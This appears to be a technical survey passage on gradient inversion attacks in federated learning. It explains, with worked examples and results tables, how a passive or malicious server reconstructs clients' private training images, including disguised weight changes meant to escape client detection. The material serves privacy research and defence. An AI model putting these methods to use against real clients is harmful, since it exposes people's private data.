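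Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the bias gradients contain further information. If the server first divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, the coefficients in every mixture sum to 1. In the example above, the bias gradients of A and B are −0.1 and 0.2, so the ratios are (−0.5, 1.2, −0.8, 1.8) and (0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.45). A third of A's ratios plus two thirds of B's gives (0, 0.6, 0, 0.9), which is the first embedding at its correct size.

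Two such ratios define a line that contains both embeddings. For a larger batch, the line becomes a flat space whose dimension is one less than the number of images. Bouros and Liavas still search mainly by gradient matching, but add a penalty when the input of a dense layer leaves this space. They can apply this penalty at every dense layer that has enough active neurons, while Kariyappa and colleagues use only one dense layer. Bouros and Liavas report substantially better reconstructions than their baselines in certain settings.

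The server doesn't need to know the number of images in advance either. Without noise, it can usually read the number from the rank of the weight gradient, which is the number of independent rows. Bouros and Liavas found that guessing a moderately larger number generally did no harm and sometimes helped. For such guesses, they scored only the best reconstructions, as many as there were images, so their result applies only if the attacker can recognise and discard the bad ones, which is usually easy with photographs.

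### Choosing weights that preserve more of the image

*Maximum Knowledge Orthogonality Reconstruction with Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wang, Velipasalar and Gursoy, 2023) drops the assumption of a passive server. The server keeps the standard architecture but changes some of the weights so that the dense layers separate the images in a batch and the embedding holds as much of each image as possible. The method, MKOR, needs no iterative search. It decodes 100 small images in under two minutes on a CPU, compared with eight hours on GPUs for optimisation-based methods.

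In the dense layers, the server separates the images by class. It arranges some of the first dense layer's neurons in pairs and makes the weights and bias of one neuron a negative multiple of the other's. For any image, one neuron in each pair has a positive output, which ReLU keeps. The later dense layers connect each pair to one class's output with positive weights and to the other classes' outputs with weights close to zero, so the gradient that reaches the pair comes almost entirely from that one class's output.

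If the batch contains only one image of that class, the ratio formula returns its embedding, and if it contains several, the formula returns a blend of their embeddings. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a batch of 100 images with 100 equally likely classes, about 37 images on average will be the only one of their class.

This reasoning depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that an image produces no derivative at the outputs for classes other than its own. With softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, the image produces a derivative at each of those outputs proportional to the probability that the network assigns to that class. The separation is exact only if this probability is zero, and nearly exact only if it is very small.

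The convolutional layers can't copy the whole image into VGG-16's embedding, because the embedding has too few values and the network uses max pooling, so the server has to choose what the embedding should contain. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the difference between them is mostly predictable, while their sum gives the attacker new information. Wang and colleagues call this principle knowledge orthogonality, and they therefore use the embedding for the brightness of small regions instead of for edges.

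With max pooling, the server can't obtain the sum of a region directly, but it can obtain the largest and smallest values. The first convolutional layer copies each colour value x into one map and 1 − x into another. After pooling, the first map gives the region's maximum and the second gives 1 minus its minimum. Later layers make four copies of each map and shift one right, one down and one diagonally, so the next pooling layer summarises four overlapping regions instead of one.

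For example, a row of four pixels might have the values 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, with pooling over pairs. The first pair has a maximum of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.2, so the second pixel lies between these values. A shifted copy adds the pair formed by the second and third pixels, with a maximum of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.5, which narrows the range for the second pixel to between 0.5 and 0.7. The server guesses the midpoint, 0.6, which is closer to the true value of 0.7 than the 0.45 it would have guessed without the shifted copy.

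In VGG-16, Wang and colleagues use three layers with shifted copies and expect a resolution between 7 × 7 and 56 × 56. There are three colours with two versions of each, and each of the three layers multiplies the number of maps by four, giving 384 maps, or 75% of the 512 available. For LeNet5, a small network with average pooling, the server doesn't need the reversed maps, because average pooling already gives the sum of a region up to a known factor.

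They also try to hide the changes from the client. The server shuffles the order of the maps, adds small random numbers to the weights that would otherwise be zero, and leaves most weights unchanged. In the most heavily altered layer, 332,160 of the 2,359,808 weights (14%) change, and across the whole network less than 1% do. A client that looks for layers full of zeros would miss these changes, but one that looks for neurons with opposite weights could still find the pairs.

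Wang and colleagues tested each network in its original form and with strides in place of the pooling layers. The scores below are average SSIM values, where 1 means the images are identical.

| Images and network | Batch | Original network | Strides instead of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, LeNet5 | 100, random | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 100, one per class | 0.87 | 1.00 |
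| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1,000, one per class | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1,000, random | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The MNIST scores are low partly because a batch of 100 has about ten images of each digit, and the server recovers blends of them. Gradient matching did even worse, with an average of 0.13. On CIFAR-100, with one image per class, gradient matching averaged 0.37 and MKOR averaged 0.87.

The gap between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet is consistent with the size of the embedding. VGG-16's 25,088 features are about eight times the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour CIFAR image, but only a sixth of the number in a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. The expected resolution of at most 56 × 56 is enough for the CIFAR image but much too coarse for the ImageNet one.

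For the same reason, the perfect ImageNet score in the last column is not evidence that replacing the pooling layers alone would expose full-size photographs. If strides halved the image's width and height five times, as VGG-16's pooling layers do, and the last layer kept its 512 maps, the embedding would still be too small for an exact copy. The modified network must therefore have passed more values to the dense layer than the original does.

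## Solving for the input from the convolutional gradients

A passive server can also treat each convolutional layer as a set of linear equations in which the layer's input is the unknown. It starts from the feature map that the ratio formula recovers at the first dense layer, solves for the input of the last convolutional layer, and works back one layer at a time to the image. If every layer provides enough equations, the server recovers the image itself rather than one of the many images that fit the features.

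### Two sets of equations

The first set, the weight constraints, comes from the forward pass. The layer computes its output z by multiplying its input x by weights that the server knows. The server obtains z by inverting the activation function on the next layer's input, and each value of z then gives one linear equation in x.

The second set, the gradient constraints, comes from the backward pass. Each weight's gradient is a sum of input values, each multiplied by an entry of δ. If the server knows δ, every weight gives one linear equation in x.

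In the earlier example, the input was (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9) and δ was (−0.4, −0.1, −0.3). If the kernel is (1, 2) and the bias is 0, the three outputs are 1.6, 1.7 and 2.3, and the server has five equations:

- x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.6
- x₂ + 2x₃ = 1.7
- x₃ + 2x₄ = 2.3
- −0.4x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 0.3x₃ = −0.30
- −0.4x₂ − 0.1x₃ − 0.3x₄ = −0.60

The first three equations are weight constraints and the last two are gradient constraints. Neither set alone determines the four unknowns, but together they have only one solution, the true input. The earlier false input (0.425, 0.7, 0.2, 1.0) satisfies both gradient constraints but fails the first equation.

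The weight constraints require an activation function that the server can undo. Sigmoid and tanh qualify, and so does Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. With ordinary ReLU, when the output is zero, the server can tell only that z was zero or negative, so it cannot write an equation for it.

### Carrying δ backwards

As in a chain of dense layers, the server propagates the dense layer's δ back through the weights to get the derivative of the loss with respect to each value that entered the layer. It then multiplies each derivative by the slope of the convolutional layer's activation function at that point to get the convolutional layer's δ.

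To go back another layer, the server needs the derivative with respect to the convolutional layer's input. Each input value affects several outputs, so the server adds up the effects. In the example, x₂ enters z₁ with weight 2 and z₂ with weight 1, so its derivative is −0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.9. The derivatives for all four inputs are −0.4, −0.9, −0.5 and −0.6. Multiplying them by the slopes of the previous activation function gives the previous layer's δ.

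The server can usually work out these slopes from the activation function's output alone. For an output y, the slope is y(1 − y) for a sigmoid and 1 − y² for tanh. For ReLU, the slope is 1 where the output is positive and 0 where it is zero. ReLU therefore prevents the server from recovering some values of z, but not from computing δ.

### Counting the equations

A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image gives 27 gradient constraints, one for each weight. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a server that uses only gradient constraints needs at least 114 filters (3,072 / 27, rounded up) to solve for them.

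The number of colour channels does not affect this result. A weight's gradient contains input values only from the channel that the weight multiplies, so each filter gives nine equations for the 1,024 values of each channel. The server can solve for each channel separately, using the same coefficients for all three.

Layers near the image provide many more weight constraints. With padding and a stride of one, each filter has 1,024 outputs, so three filters give 3,072 equations. With a stride of two, each filter has 256 outputs, so the server needs 12 filters to get the same number.

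Deeper in the network, the maps are smaller and more numerous, so each filter gives fewer weight constraints and more gradient constraints. Suppose a layer receives 64 maps of 8 × 8 values, or 4,096 unknowns. Each padded 3 × 3 filter with a stride of one gives 64 weight constraints and 576 gradient constraints. The server would need 64 filters if it used weight constraints alone, or eight if it used gradient constraints alone.

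Eltaras and colleagues criticise Zhu and Blaschko for underestimating the gradient constraints. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Zhu and Blaschko were comparing gradient constraints with weight constraints in the layers closest to the image, where Eltaras and colleagues also find that weight constraints dominate.

The formulas given by Eltaras and colleagues undercount both the weight constraints and the gradient constraints. The formula for weight constraints multiplies the number of filters by the width of the output map instead of its area, and the formula for gradient constraints leaves out the number of input channels. Anyone who used these formulas to check a network would think it safer than it is.

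### Redundant equations

Exact recovery requires at least as many equations as unknowns, but some of the equations may be redundant. In the small example, one of the five equations for the four unknowns is redundant. Adding the first gradient constraint to twice the second gives −0.4x₁ − 0.9x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 0.6x₄ = −1.5. Multiplying the three weight constraints by −0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 and adding them gives the same equation. That leaves four independent equations, just enough to solve for the four unknowns.

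This overlap occurs in every convolutional layer, because the server can combine each filter's gradients with the weights of any filter in the layer, including its own. A layer with six filters therefore has 6 × 6 = 36 redundant equations if the server knows all of the layer's outputs.

The ranks that Chen and Campbell computed in 2022 agree with this. One of their networks applies six 4 × 4 filters with a stride of two to a 32 × 32 colour image. The layer gives 1,350 weight constraints and 288 gradient constraints, so by a simple count it is 1,434 equations short of the 3,072 it needs. They report a shortfall of 1,470, which is larger by 36, the square of the number of filters. Subtracting the square of the number of filters from the total number of constraints also reproduces the reported shortfall of every other rank-deficient layer in their networks.

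ReLU can also remove a pixel from all the gradient constraints by making δ zero at every output the pixel affects. Even independent equations can be so similar that small errors in them cause large errors in the solution. Their condition number measures how much such errors can grow.

### Using the layer's output alone

In *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning*, Qian, Nassar and Hansen (2020) worked out how many filters an attacker needs when using only the weight constraints. Their attack uses the ratio formula to recover the convolutional layer's output, then searches for an image that produces that output.

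Their condition is h ≥ (d/d′)²C, where h is the number of filters, C is the number of input channels, and d and d′ are the widths of the layer's input and output. This means the output must have at least as many values as the input. An active server must meet the same requirement to pass an image through a layer unchanged. For a network with several convolutional layers, they apply the condition to each layer in turn, starting from the last.

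They tested this with 5 × 5 filters, padding and a stride of two, for which the formula requires 12 filters. The mean absolute error was 2.4 with one filter, 0.21 with five and 0.04 with eleven. With the twelfth filter it fell to 0.00019, about two hundred times lower.

An attacker who ignores the convolutional gradients needs at least twelve filters. But each 5 × 5 filter on a colour image also gives 75 gradient constraints, so ten filters give 2,560 + 750 = 3,310 equations. Of these, 100 are redundant, which leaves 3,210 equations for 3,072 unknowns. An attacker who used both sets might succeed with ten filters, although Qian and colleagues did not test this.

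### Solving the network layer by layer

Zhu and Blaschko combined both sets of equations in their attack, R-GAP (recursive gradient attack on privacy), which also works when no layer has a bias.

The method is explained for a network that sorts images into two classes. Let μ be the network's output, with its sign reversed if the image belongs to the negative class, so that μ is positive when the network is right. With ReLU or Leaky ReLU, multiplying each weight in a layer by its gradient and adding the products gives the same number in every layer. This number is μ times the derivative of the loss with respect to μ, which for the logistic loss is −μ/(1 + e^μ). The server computes the number from the weights and gradients, solves for μ and then calculates δ for the last layer.

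When the network classifies an image correctly, two values of μ usually fit. For instance, μ = 0.5 and μ = 2.5 both give about −0.19. Zhu and Blaschko call the image that belongs to the wrong value twin data. If the true value is 2.5, the twin is the same image at about a fifth of its brightness, so a server that recovers the twin has still recovered the picture. In a network without biases, dimming the image by this factor also divides μ by five, but it makes the derivative of the loss about five times larger, so the gradients stay the same.

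R-GAP then works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it combines the weight and gradient constraints and solves them with the pseudoinverse, which returns the input with the smallest squared error in the equations. If several inputs fit equally well, the pseudoinverse returns the one with the smallest sum of squared values.

#### Virtual constraints and the rank analysis index

A layer can also inherit constraints from the layer before it. Suppose the previous layer has two inputs, a and b, and three outputs, a, b and a + b. The third output is always the sum of the first two. If the next layer provides only two equations for its three inputs, this relation can serve as the third equation.

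Zhu and Blaschko call such relations virtual constraints. They occur when a layer has more outputs than inputs. An activation function between the two layers usually makes the relation nonlinear, so R-GAP can't include it in its linear equations. Gradient matching uses the relation automatically, since it searches only over feature maps that some image could have produced.

They use these counts to define the rank analysis index of a layer as the number of unknown inputs minus the numbers of weight, gradient and virtual constraints. Exact recovery is impossible if the index is positive, and possible if it is negative and enough of the equations are independent. The layer with the highest index limits recovery for the whole network. The index counts equations without computing their rank, so it does not account for redundant equations.

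They compared the index with gradient matching results on five networks, using CIFAR-10 images. They measured the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the original and recovered pixel values. The two networks with negative indices, −484 and −208, had errors of 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The network with an index of 316 had an error of 0.013, and the two with an index of 405 had errors of 0.056 and 0.063. Extra parameters in later layers did not help the attacker when the first layer had too few equations.

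#### R-GAP's results

Zhu and Blaschko compared R-GAP with DLG (deep leakage from gradients), an early (2019) gradient-matching attack. The main test network, CNN6, has enough weight and gradient constraints at every layer. A second version, CNN6-d, has fewer channels after its second convolutional layer and needs virtual constraints. They also attacked a version of LeNet with two activation functions. The table gives the MSE. They write that errors of about 10⁻⁴ or less are invisible.

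| Network | R-GAP | DLG |
|---|---|---|
| CNN6, CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| CNN6-d, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
| LeNet with sigmoid | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| LeNet with Leaky ReLU | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁻² |

R-GAP failed on CNN6-d because it couldn't use the virtual constraints, while DLG did about as well as before. In LeNet, the condition number of the first convolutional layer was about 18,000 with sigmoid and 1,200 with Leaky ReLU, so errors from the later layers grew more in the sigmoid network. According to Zhu and Blaschko, the same sensitivity helped DLG because it could match the gradients only by getting very close to the true image.

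They also found that the attacker can tell which of the two attacks gave the better reconstruction without seeing the original, because the better one has less speckled noise. Choosing the less noisy reconstruction for each image lowered the error on CNN6 to 0.0069.

### Adding a search to the linear equations

*Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Chen and Campbell, 2021) included the virtual constraints in an attack called COPA (combined optimisation attack). At each convolutional layer, COPA searches for the input with the smallest squared error in the weight and gradient constraints. It adds a penalty, called the pull-back constraint, if the previous layer could not have produced that input. To calculate the penalty, the server undoes the activation function and measures how much of the result lies outside the range of outputs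 that the previous layer's weights allow.

COPA also restricts the search to values that the previous activation function can produce. For tanh, these lie between −1 and 1. R-GAP's pseudoinverse has no such restriction, so it can give a value such as 1.2, which has no inverse under tanh.

COPA did not improve on R-GAP in the reported examples. On a three-layer network with enough independent equations, both attacks recovered two test images almost exactly. On a network with a stride of two in both convolutional layers, COPA's MSE was 0.19 for each image, or about 0.07 after smoothing, compared with about 0.05 for R-GAP. Chen and Campbell concluded that the pull-back constraint had little effect.

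They dropped the virtual constraints in 2022, arguing that these become redundant if the server solves the equations of all layers together. This is correct, since the virtual constraints follow from the previous layer's weight constraints, but their new method still solves one layer at a time, so the argument does not quite justify leaving them out. Their other reason, that including the constraints brought very little improvement, is more convincing.

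The 2022 method starts with R-GAP's solution and corrects it with gradient matching. This helps when there are too few equations to determine the input, because the pseudoinverse then returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which need not be the real image. With only the two gradient constraints in the small example, the pseudoinverse would return about (0.23, 0.92, 0.39, 0.65), which satisfies both equations but is quite far from (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9). Gradient matching, again with a total variation penalty, can look for a better candidate among the inputs that satisfy the equations.

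Chen and Campbell tested the method on eight untrained networks and on trained versions of two of them, with two images for each. In eight of these ten cases the network had too few independent equations, and the correction lowered R-GAP's error in six of the eight. The largest reduction was from 0.0346 to 0.0051. In the other two cases R-GAP was already almost exact, and the correction raised the error slightly, to 0.0008 and 0.0020.

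They also proposed a security measure based on the actual rank of each layer's equations. It sums the shortfalls of all convolutional layers, giving the first layer full weight and later layers progressively less, because information missing near the image is harder to replace. All the attacks they compared did poorly on a network with a single filter in its first layer, even though its second layer had no shortfall.

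### Networks with ReLU

All of these methods need to undo the activation function, at least for most values. *R-CONV*, published in 2024, avoids this by using the gradient constraints alone. These constraints require δ but not z, and the server can calculate δ even with ReLU because ReLU's derivative depends only on which outputs were positive.

The attack therefore depends on the number of filters. In one test network, CNN6-O, the last convolutional layer has three filters instead of CNN6's 128. Three 3 × 3 filters give 27 gradient constraints per input channel, enough for maps of up to 5 × 5 values, so a few filters can be enough late in a network.

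The first layer is usually a bigger obstacle. The version of LeNet that DLG used has 12 filters of size 5 × 5 in its first layer, which give 900 gradient constraints for the 3,072 values of a colour image. With ReLU, each positive output adds one weight constraint, so exact recovery requires at least 2,172 of the layer's 3,072 outputs (71%) to be positive. With gradient constraints alone, the layer would need 41 filters. The claim that the attack works with ReLU therefore applies only to networks whose early layers have enough filters or enough positive outputs.

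The reported results compare *R-CONV* with DLG on CIFAR-100 and MNIST images and with R-GAP on CIFAR-10 images. PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio.

| Attack | MSE | PSNR (dB) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-CONV, compared with DLG | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 114.68 | 6.33 |
| DLG | 0.0933 | 62.62 | 60.66 |
| R-CONV, compared with R-GAP | 2.88 × 10⁻⁹ | 150.12 | 2.49 |
| R-GAP | 0.0056 | 76.73 | 232.45 |

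The PSNR values are not comparable with those of Geiping and colleagues. An MSE of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to about 67 decibels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table's 114.68 comes from combining that error with a maximum pixel value of 255, which adds about 48 decibels. DLG's reconstruction is therefore poor, even though its 62.62 would be an excellent score on the usual scale.

The comparison also averages over several networks and activation functions, including ReLU, for which neither competing attack is well suited. Some of the *R-CONV* runs used LeNet-O and CNN6-O, which have fewer filters than the networks that DLG and R-GAP attacked. Zhu and Blaschko measured an error of only 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ for DLG on LeNet with sigmoid, so the table is evidence for an advantage with ReLU, not in every network. *R-CONV* was about ninety times faster than R-GAP, which is plausible because solving for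 one channel at a time involves much smaller sets of equations.

Some newer activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, are a problem for the attack. Both fall slightly below zero before they rise, so a negative output can come from two inputs where the function has different slopes, and the server can't calculate δ from the output alone. But a positive output has only one possible input, so only the negative values in each feature map are ambiguous.

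#### Larger images

Eltaras and colleagues extended the attack to larger images in 2025. With gradient constraints alone, the first layer would need 502 filters of size 5 × 5 to recover a 112 × 112 image. They therefore used weight constraints for the first two convolutional layers and gradient constraints for the last two. On a version of LeNet with extra filters, they recovered 64 × 64 ImageNet images almost perfectly. At 112 × 112, the recovered images were visibly worse, though still better than R-GAP's.

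Weight constraints bring back the need for activation functions that the server can invert, a limitation that Eltaras and colleagues state. Their results for larger images therefore do not apply to ordinary ReLU networks.

### Pooling, trained weights and batches

None of these six papers reports solving the equations of a network with max pooling or dropout. Qian and colleagues set the pooling size to 1, which leaves the feature maps unchanged, and Chen and Campbell excluded pooling from both studies. The versions of LeNet and CNN6 in the other tests shrink their feature maps with strides. Eltaras and colleagues name max pooling as a possible defence because it discards local information, but they do not test how it changes δ or the number of equations.

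Most of the tests also used untrained networks with random weights, but Chen and Campbell trained two four-layer networks on pictures of cars and birds. R-GAP's error rose from 0.055 to 0.217 on one and fell from 0.041 to 0.034 on the other. Training didn't change the number of equations each network lacked, so the increase on the first must have another cause. Chen and Campbell suggest that trained networks produce smaller and less varied gradients. Two networks and two images are too few to tell how well these attacks would work late in training.

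With a batch, each gradient constraint contains the unknown values of every image, with each image's values multiplied by its own δ. A second image doubles the number of unknowns but adds no gradient constraints. Zhu and Blaschko show that R-GAP then returns a mixture of the images. Chen and Campbell consider only single images.

The 2025 extension by Eltaras and colleagues handles batches by separating the images at the dense layer before solving any convolutional equations. It relies on classes for which one image in the batch produces almost all of the gradient. The server then traces each separated feature map back through the network using only weight constraints, so this version also needs an invertible activation function. On CIFAR-100, it recovered all 8 images in a batch of 8, 15 of 16, 24 of 32 and 32 of 48. Not every analytic attack is limited to small batches. Shariati and Alambardar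 Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, report that a passive attacker recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images.

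## Separating the images of a batch

Identity maps, feature-map searches and most of the equation-solving attacks begin with the ratio formula at a dense layer. When the client averages gradients over a batch, this formula returns only a weighted mix of the images. Fowl and colleagues write that people generally regard this kind of aggregation as the main source of security in federated learning.

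With ReLU, the mix includes only the images that activate the neuron. If only one image in the batch activates it, the ratio formula returns that image exactly, however large the batch is.

### The chance of a single activation

Suppose each of B images activates a neuron with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that only a particular image activates it is q(1 − q)^(B−1). These B cases, one for each image, are mutually exclusive, so the probability that exactly one image activates the neuron is Bq(1 − q)^(B−1).

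If each image independently activates a neuron with probability q, the chance that exactly one image in a batch of 100 activates it is about 3% at q = 0.05, because five images do so on average. The chance rises to 37% at q = 0.01, then falls to 9% at q = 0.001, because usually no image activates the neuron. It is highest at q = 1/B, where B is the batch size, and approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as the batch grows. *QBI* (Nowak, Bott and colleagues, 2024) derives this limit for attacks of this kind.

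The server also needs different neurons to isolate different images. At q = 0.01, a neuron has a 0.37% chance of isolating a particular image out of the 100. With 1,000 independent neurons, the chance that none isolates that image is (1 − 0.0037)^1000, or about 2.5%, so the server would recover 97.5% of the batch on average. This share is the extraction-recall, which counts only examples recovered individually and without error.

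Real images are not independent, which helps a passive server. Boenisch and colleagues found that roughly 5% of the active neurons in a randomly initialised layer isolated a CIFAR-10 or ImageNet image. If a neuron responded to each image independently with probability 0.5, the chance of it activating for exactly one image in a batch of 100 would be less than one in 10²⁷. The likely reason for the higher rate is that q differs from neuron to neuron. Pixel values are never negative, so a neuron whose random weights have a clearly negative sum stays inactive for most images, and a few neurons have a q near 0.01 by chance.

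### Trap weights

Boenisch and colleagues produce such neurons on purpose. For each neuron, the server sets a random half of the weights to negative values drawn from a normal distribution. It gives the other half the same values in random order, with the signs reversed and multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1. The negative weights then outweigh the positive ones, so an image activates the neuron only if its brighter pixels fall on the positive weights.

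With four pixels and s = 0.9, the weights might be (−1, −0.5, 0.9, 0.45). A flat grey image with every pixel at 0.6 gives a weighted sum of −0.09, which does not activate the neuron. The image (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9) gives 0.305, which activates it, but the same pixels in reverse order give −0.43, which does not. Another neuron has negative weights on different pixels, so it may isolate a different image.

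The factor s controls q, and small changes in s greatly affect recall. For batches of 100 ImageNet images and 1,000 neurons, recall was 45.7% at s = 0.99. At 0.98, only 4% of the neurons were active and recall dropped to 4.9%. At 0.995, nearly all of them were active, most for several images at once, and recall was 5.5%. Boenisch and colleagues tuned s on a small batch of similar data. They also showed that a server without such data could tune s on images that leaked passively in the first round.

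The next table gives the extraction-recall for batches of 100 with 1,000 neurons.

| Images | Random weights | Trap weights | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6% | 54% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 54% | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | 22% | 46% | 0.99 |

The two columns come from different kinds of network. With random weights, the dense layer was the first layer and received the images directly. In the tests of trap weights on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the images first passed through convolutional layers that Boenisch and colleagues had turned into identity maps. These layers leave the pixels unchanged, so the comparison between the weights is fair. But the passive figures don't apply to an ordinary convolutional network, where a neuron activated by only one image would give the server that image's embedding rather than its pixels. Recovering more than half (57.9%) of an ImageNet batch of 100, the result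 mentioned in the paper's summary, took 3,000 neurons.

Trap weights brought q very close to its best value on ImageNet. At s = 0.99, 65.5% of the 1,000 neurons were active, and 51.4% of the active neurons, about 337, isolated an image. If each had isolated one of the 100 images at random, they would have covered about 97 images, but they covered only 46. Many neurons must therefore have isolated the same images, while other images never activated a neuron alone. High-contrast images probably have an advantage, because their weighted sums vary more from neuron to neuron relative to their overall brightness.

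The convolutional layers matter again when the client trains for several epochs. In a dense network on CIFAR-10, with five batches of ten images per client, recall rose slightly, from 58.4% after one local epoch to 62% after five. But when convolutional layers with identity filters came first, the copies became less accurate as training changed the filters. For CIFAR-10, the distance between the original and the copy was 0.00004 after one epoch and 0.92 after five, which is still small for an image of 3,072 values. For ImageNet, it rose from 0.0014 after one epoch to 139 after two. Over 150,528 values, that is an error of about 0.36 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, too large for a recognisable picture.

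### Calculating the bias instead of tuning the weights

Nowak and colleagues lower q with the bias and leave the weights random. Their method assumes that the client normalises its data, so that each of the M input values has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With weights from a standard normal distribution, the weighted sum then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √M, and for large M it approximately follows a bell curve. The server can look up the bias that leaves a probability of 1/B above zero:

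b = Φ⁻¹(1/B) × √M

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For B = 100 its value is −2.33, so the bias is about −129 for a CIFAR-10 image and −903 for a full-size ImageNet image. To compute the bias, the server needs only the batch size and the number of inputs, not sample data.

They tested the method behind convolutional layers set to pass the image on. The table compares their ImageNet results with those reported for trap weights. The second column gives the recall their formula predicts for independent images. All figures are for 1,000 neurons.

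| Batch size | Predicted | QBI | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost 100% | 96.6% | 59.5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 64.8% | 45.7% |
| 200 | 84.2% | 42.7% | 28.8% |

Much of the gap between the predicted and actual results remains even with a well-chosen bias, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and some images still activate more neurons than others. A second version of the method, PAIRS, uses sample images to reduce this problem. The server tests each neuron on a batch of samples and redraws its weights until exactly one sample activates it, preferably one that no earlier neuron has isolated. This raised recall for batches of 100 from 64.8% to 68.8%. The modest gain suggests that the client's images differ too much from the samples for the neurons to isolate them as reliably.

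Normalised pixels are often negative, so the identity filters need the added bias described earlier to stop a ReLU from setting those pixels to zero. Alternatively, the server can put a normalisation layer directly before the dense layer. Nowak and colleagues also tested this, for clients that feed raw pixel values into the network.

### Subtracting one neuron from the next

Fowl and colleagues' imprint module, a malicious dense layer, can separate images even when several activate the same neuron. All its neurons have the same weights, so they measure the same property, such as average brightness, but their biases set different thresholds. An image activates every neuron whose threshold is below the image's brightness. If exactly one image's brightness falls between two neighbouring thresholds, the gradients of those two neurons differ only by that image's contribution, so subtracting one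 from the other isolates it.

Consider three images of two pixels each: A = (0.2, 0.4), B = (0.7, 0.3) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Their brightnesses are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Let their δ values, already divided by the batch size, be −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1.

| Threshold | Images that activate the neuron | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B, C | (0, −0.18) | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | B, C | (0.08, −0.02) | 0.1 |
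| 0.6 | C | (−0.06, −0.08) | −0.1 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives (−0.08, −0.16) and −0.4, and dividing the former by the latter gives A. The same division gives B from the second row minus the third, and C from the third row alone. This works only if each image has the same δ at every neuron it activates. The server arranges this by giving all the neurons identical connections to the next layer.

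The server chooses the thresholds so that an image is equally likely to fall into each interval, or bin. To do this, it only needs to know roughly how brightness varies among the clients' images. With k bins and n independent images, an image is alone in its bin with probability (1 − 1/k)^(n−1). For 64 images and 128 bins, this is 61%.

Fowl and colleagues calculate that recovering half of a batch of 64 takes 156 bins. By the formula above, 92 bins are enough for half, and 156 give 67%. The formula they use treats every possible set of bin counts as equally likely. With two images and two bins there are three such sets (both images in the first bin, both in the second, or one in each), so the chance of separation would be one third. But two images that fall independently into equally likely bins are separated half of the time. Their estimate therefore understates how many independent images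 can be recovered.

In their main experiment, Fowl and colleagues placed a module with 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet images almost perfectly, with an average score of 75.75 decibels. The malicious layer received the images directly, so this experiment did not test recovery after images have passed through convolutional layers. When they tested the attack deeper in the same network, behind near-identity maps, they recovered smaller copies of the images, as described earlier.

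Boenisch and colleagues compared trap weights with the imprint module on batches of 100. To match the recall of 1,000 neurons with trap weights, the imprint module needed about 150 neurons on ImageNet, 200 on CIFAR-10 and 400 on MNIST, where the images have similar brightness because most of each image is black. However, a client can notice the imprint module more easily because many of its rows of weights are identical. Fowl and colleagues answer that the server could shuffle the rows and add random ones.

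#### One image from thousands

A server needs only two neurons to recover a single image from a batch of B images. It sets their thresholds so that each image has probability 1/B of falling in the bin between them, and the recovery succeeds if exactly one image does. Fowl and colleagues recovered an ImageNet photograph of a minibus from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images, accurately enough to read the licence plate. For a full-size image, the two neurons have 301,056 weights, less than 3% of the parameters in a ResNet-18.

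Fowl and colleagues estimate that this succeeds once every four batches. The single-activation formula gives 37%, or about once every 2.7 batches, and the difference again comes from how they count the bins. Neither figure falls further as the batch grows, so averaging over more images makes each individual image less likely to be recovered but doesn't stop the attack from recovering one of them.

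### Keeping the clients apart

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of many clients' updates, so 100 clients with 64 images each look like a single batch of 6,400. Trap weights tuned to smaller batches work much worse on such a sum. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches of 100 images each, recall fell from 54% to 2%.

The imprint module can handle more images if the server adds neurons in proportion, at least when each client takes one training step. With several steps, the thresholds shift and subtraction becomes unreliable. Fowl and colleagues therefore designed a variant whose activation function is flat below 0 and above 1, so that each image produces a gradient at only one neuron.

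This variant stops working with many clients because of rounding. More neurons mean narrower bins, which require larger weights. Eventually the weights are so large that a 32-bit number can't record the change from a training step. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of leaked images fell to 7.57% with 15 clients and 0.95% with 30.

The LOKI attack gives each client different identity filters. In a convolutional layer with 300 filters, the first client's images pass through maps 1 to 3, the second client's through maps 4 to 6, and so on. Each client's other maps are zero. The next dense layer has separate weights for every map, so a client's update contains weight gradients only for its own three maps. After the protocol adds up all the updates, the server can still read each client's gradients separately and knows which client the images came from.

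The dense layer therefore needs only enough neurons for one client's data. Zhao and colleagues use four neurons per image, or 256 for a client with 64 images. The imprint module on its own would need 25,600 for all 100 clients.

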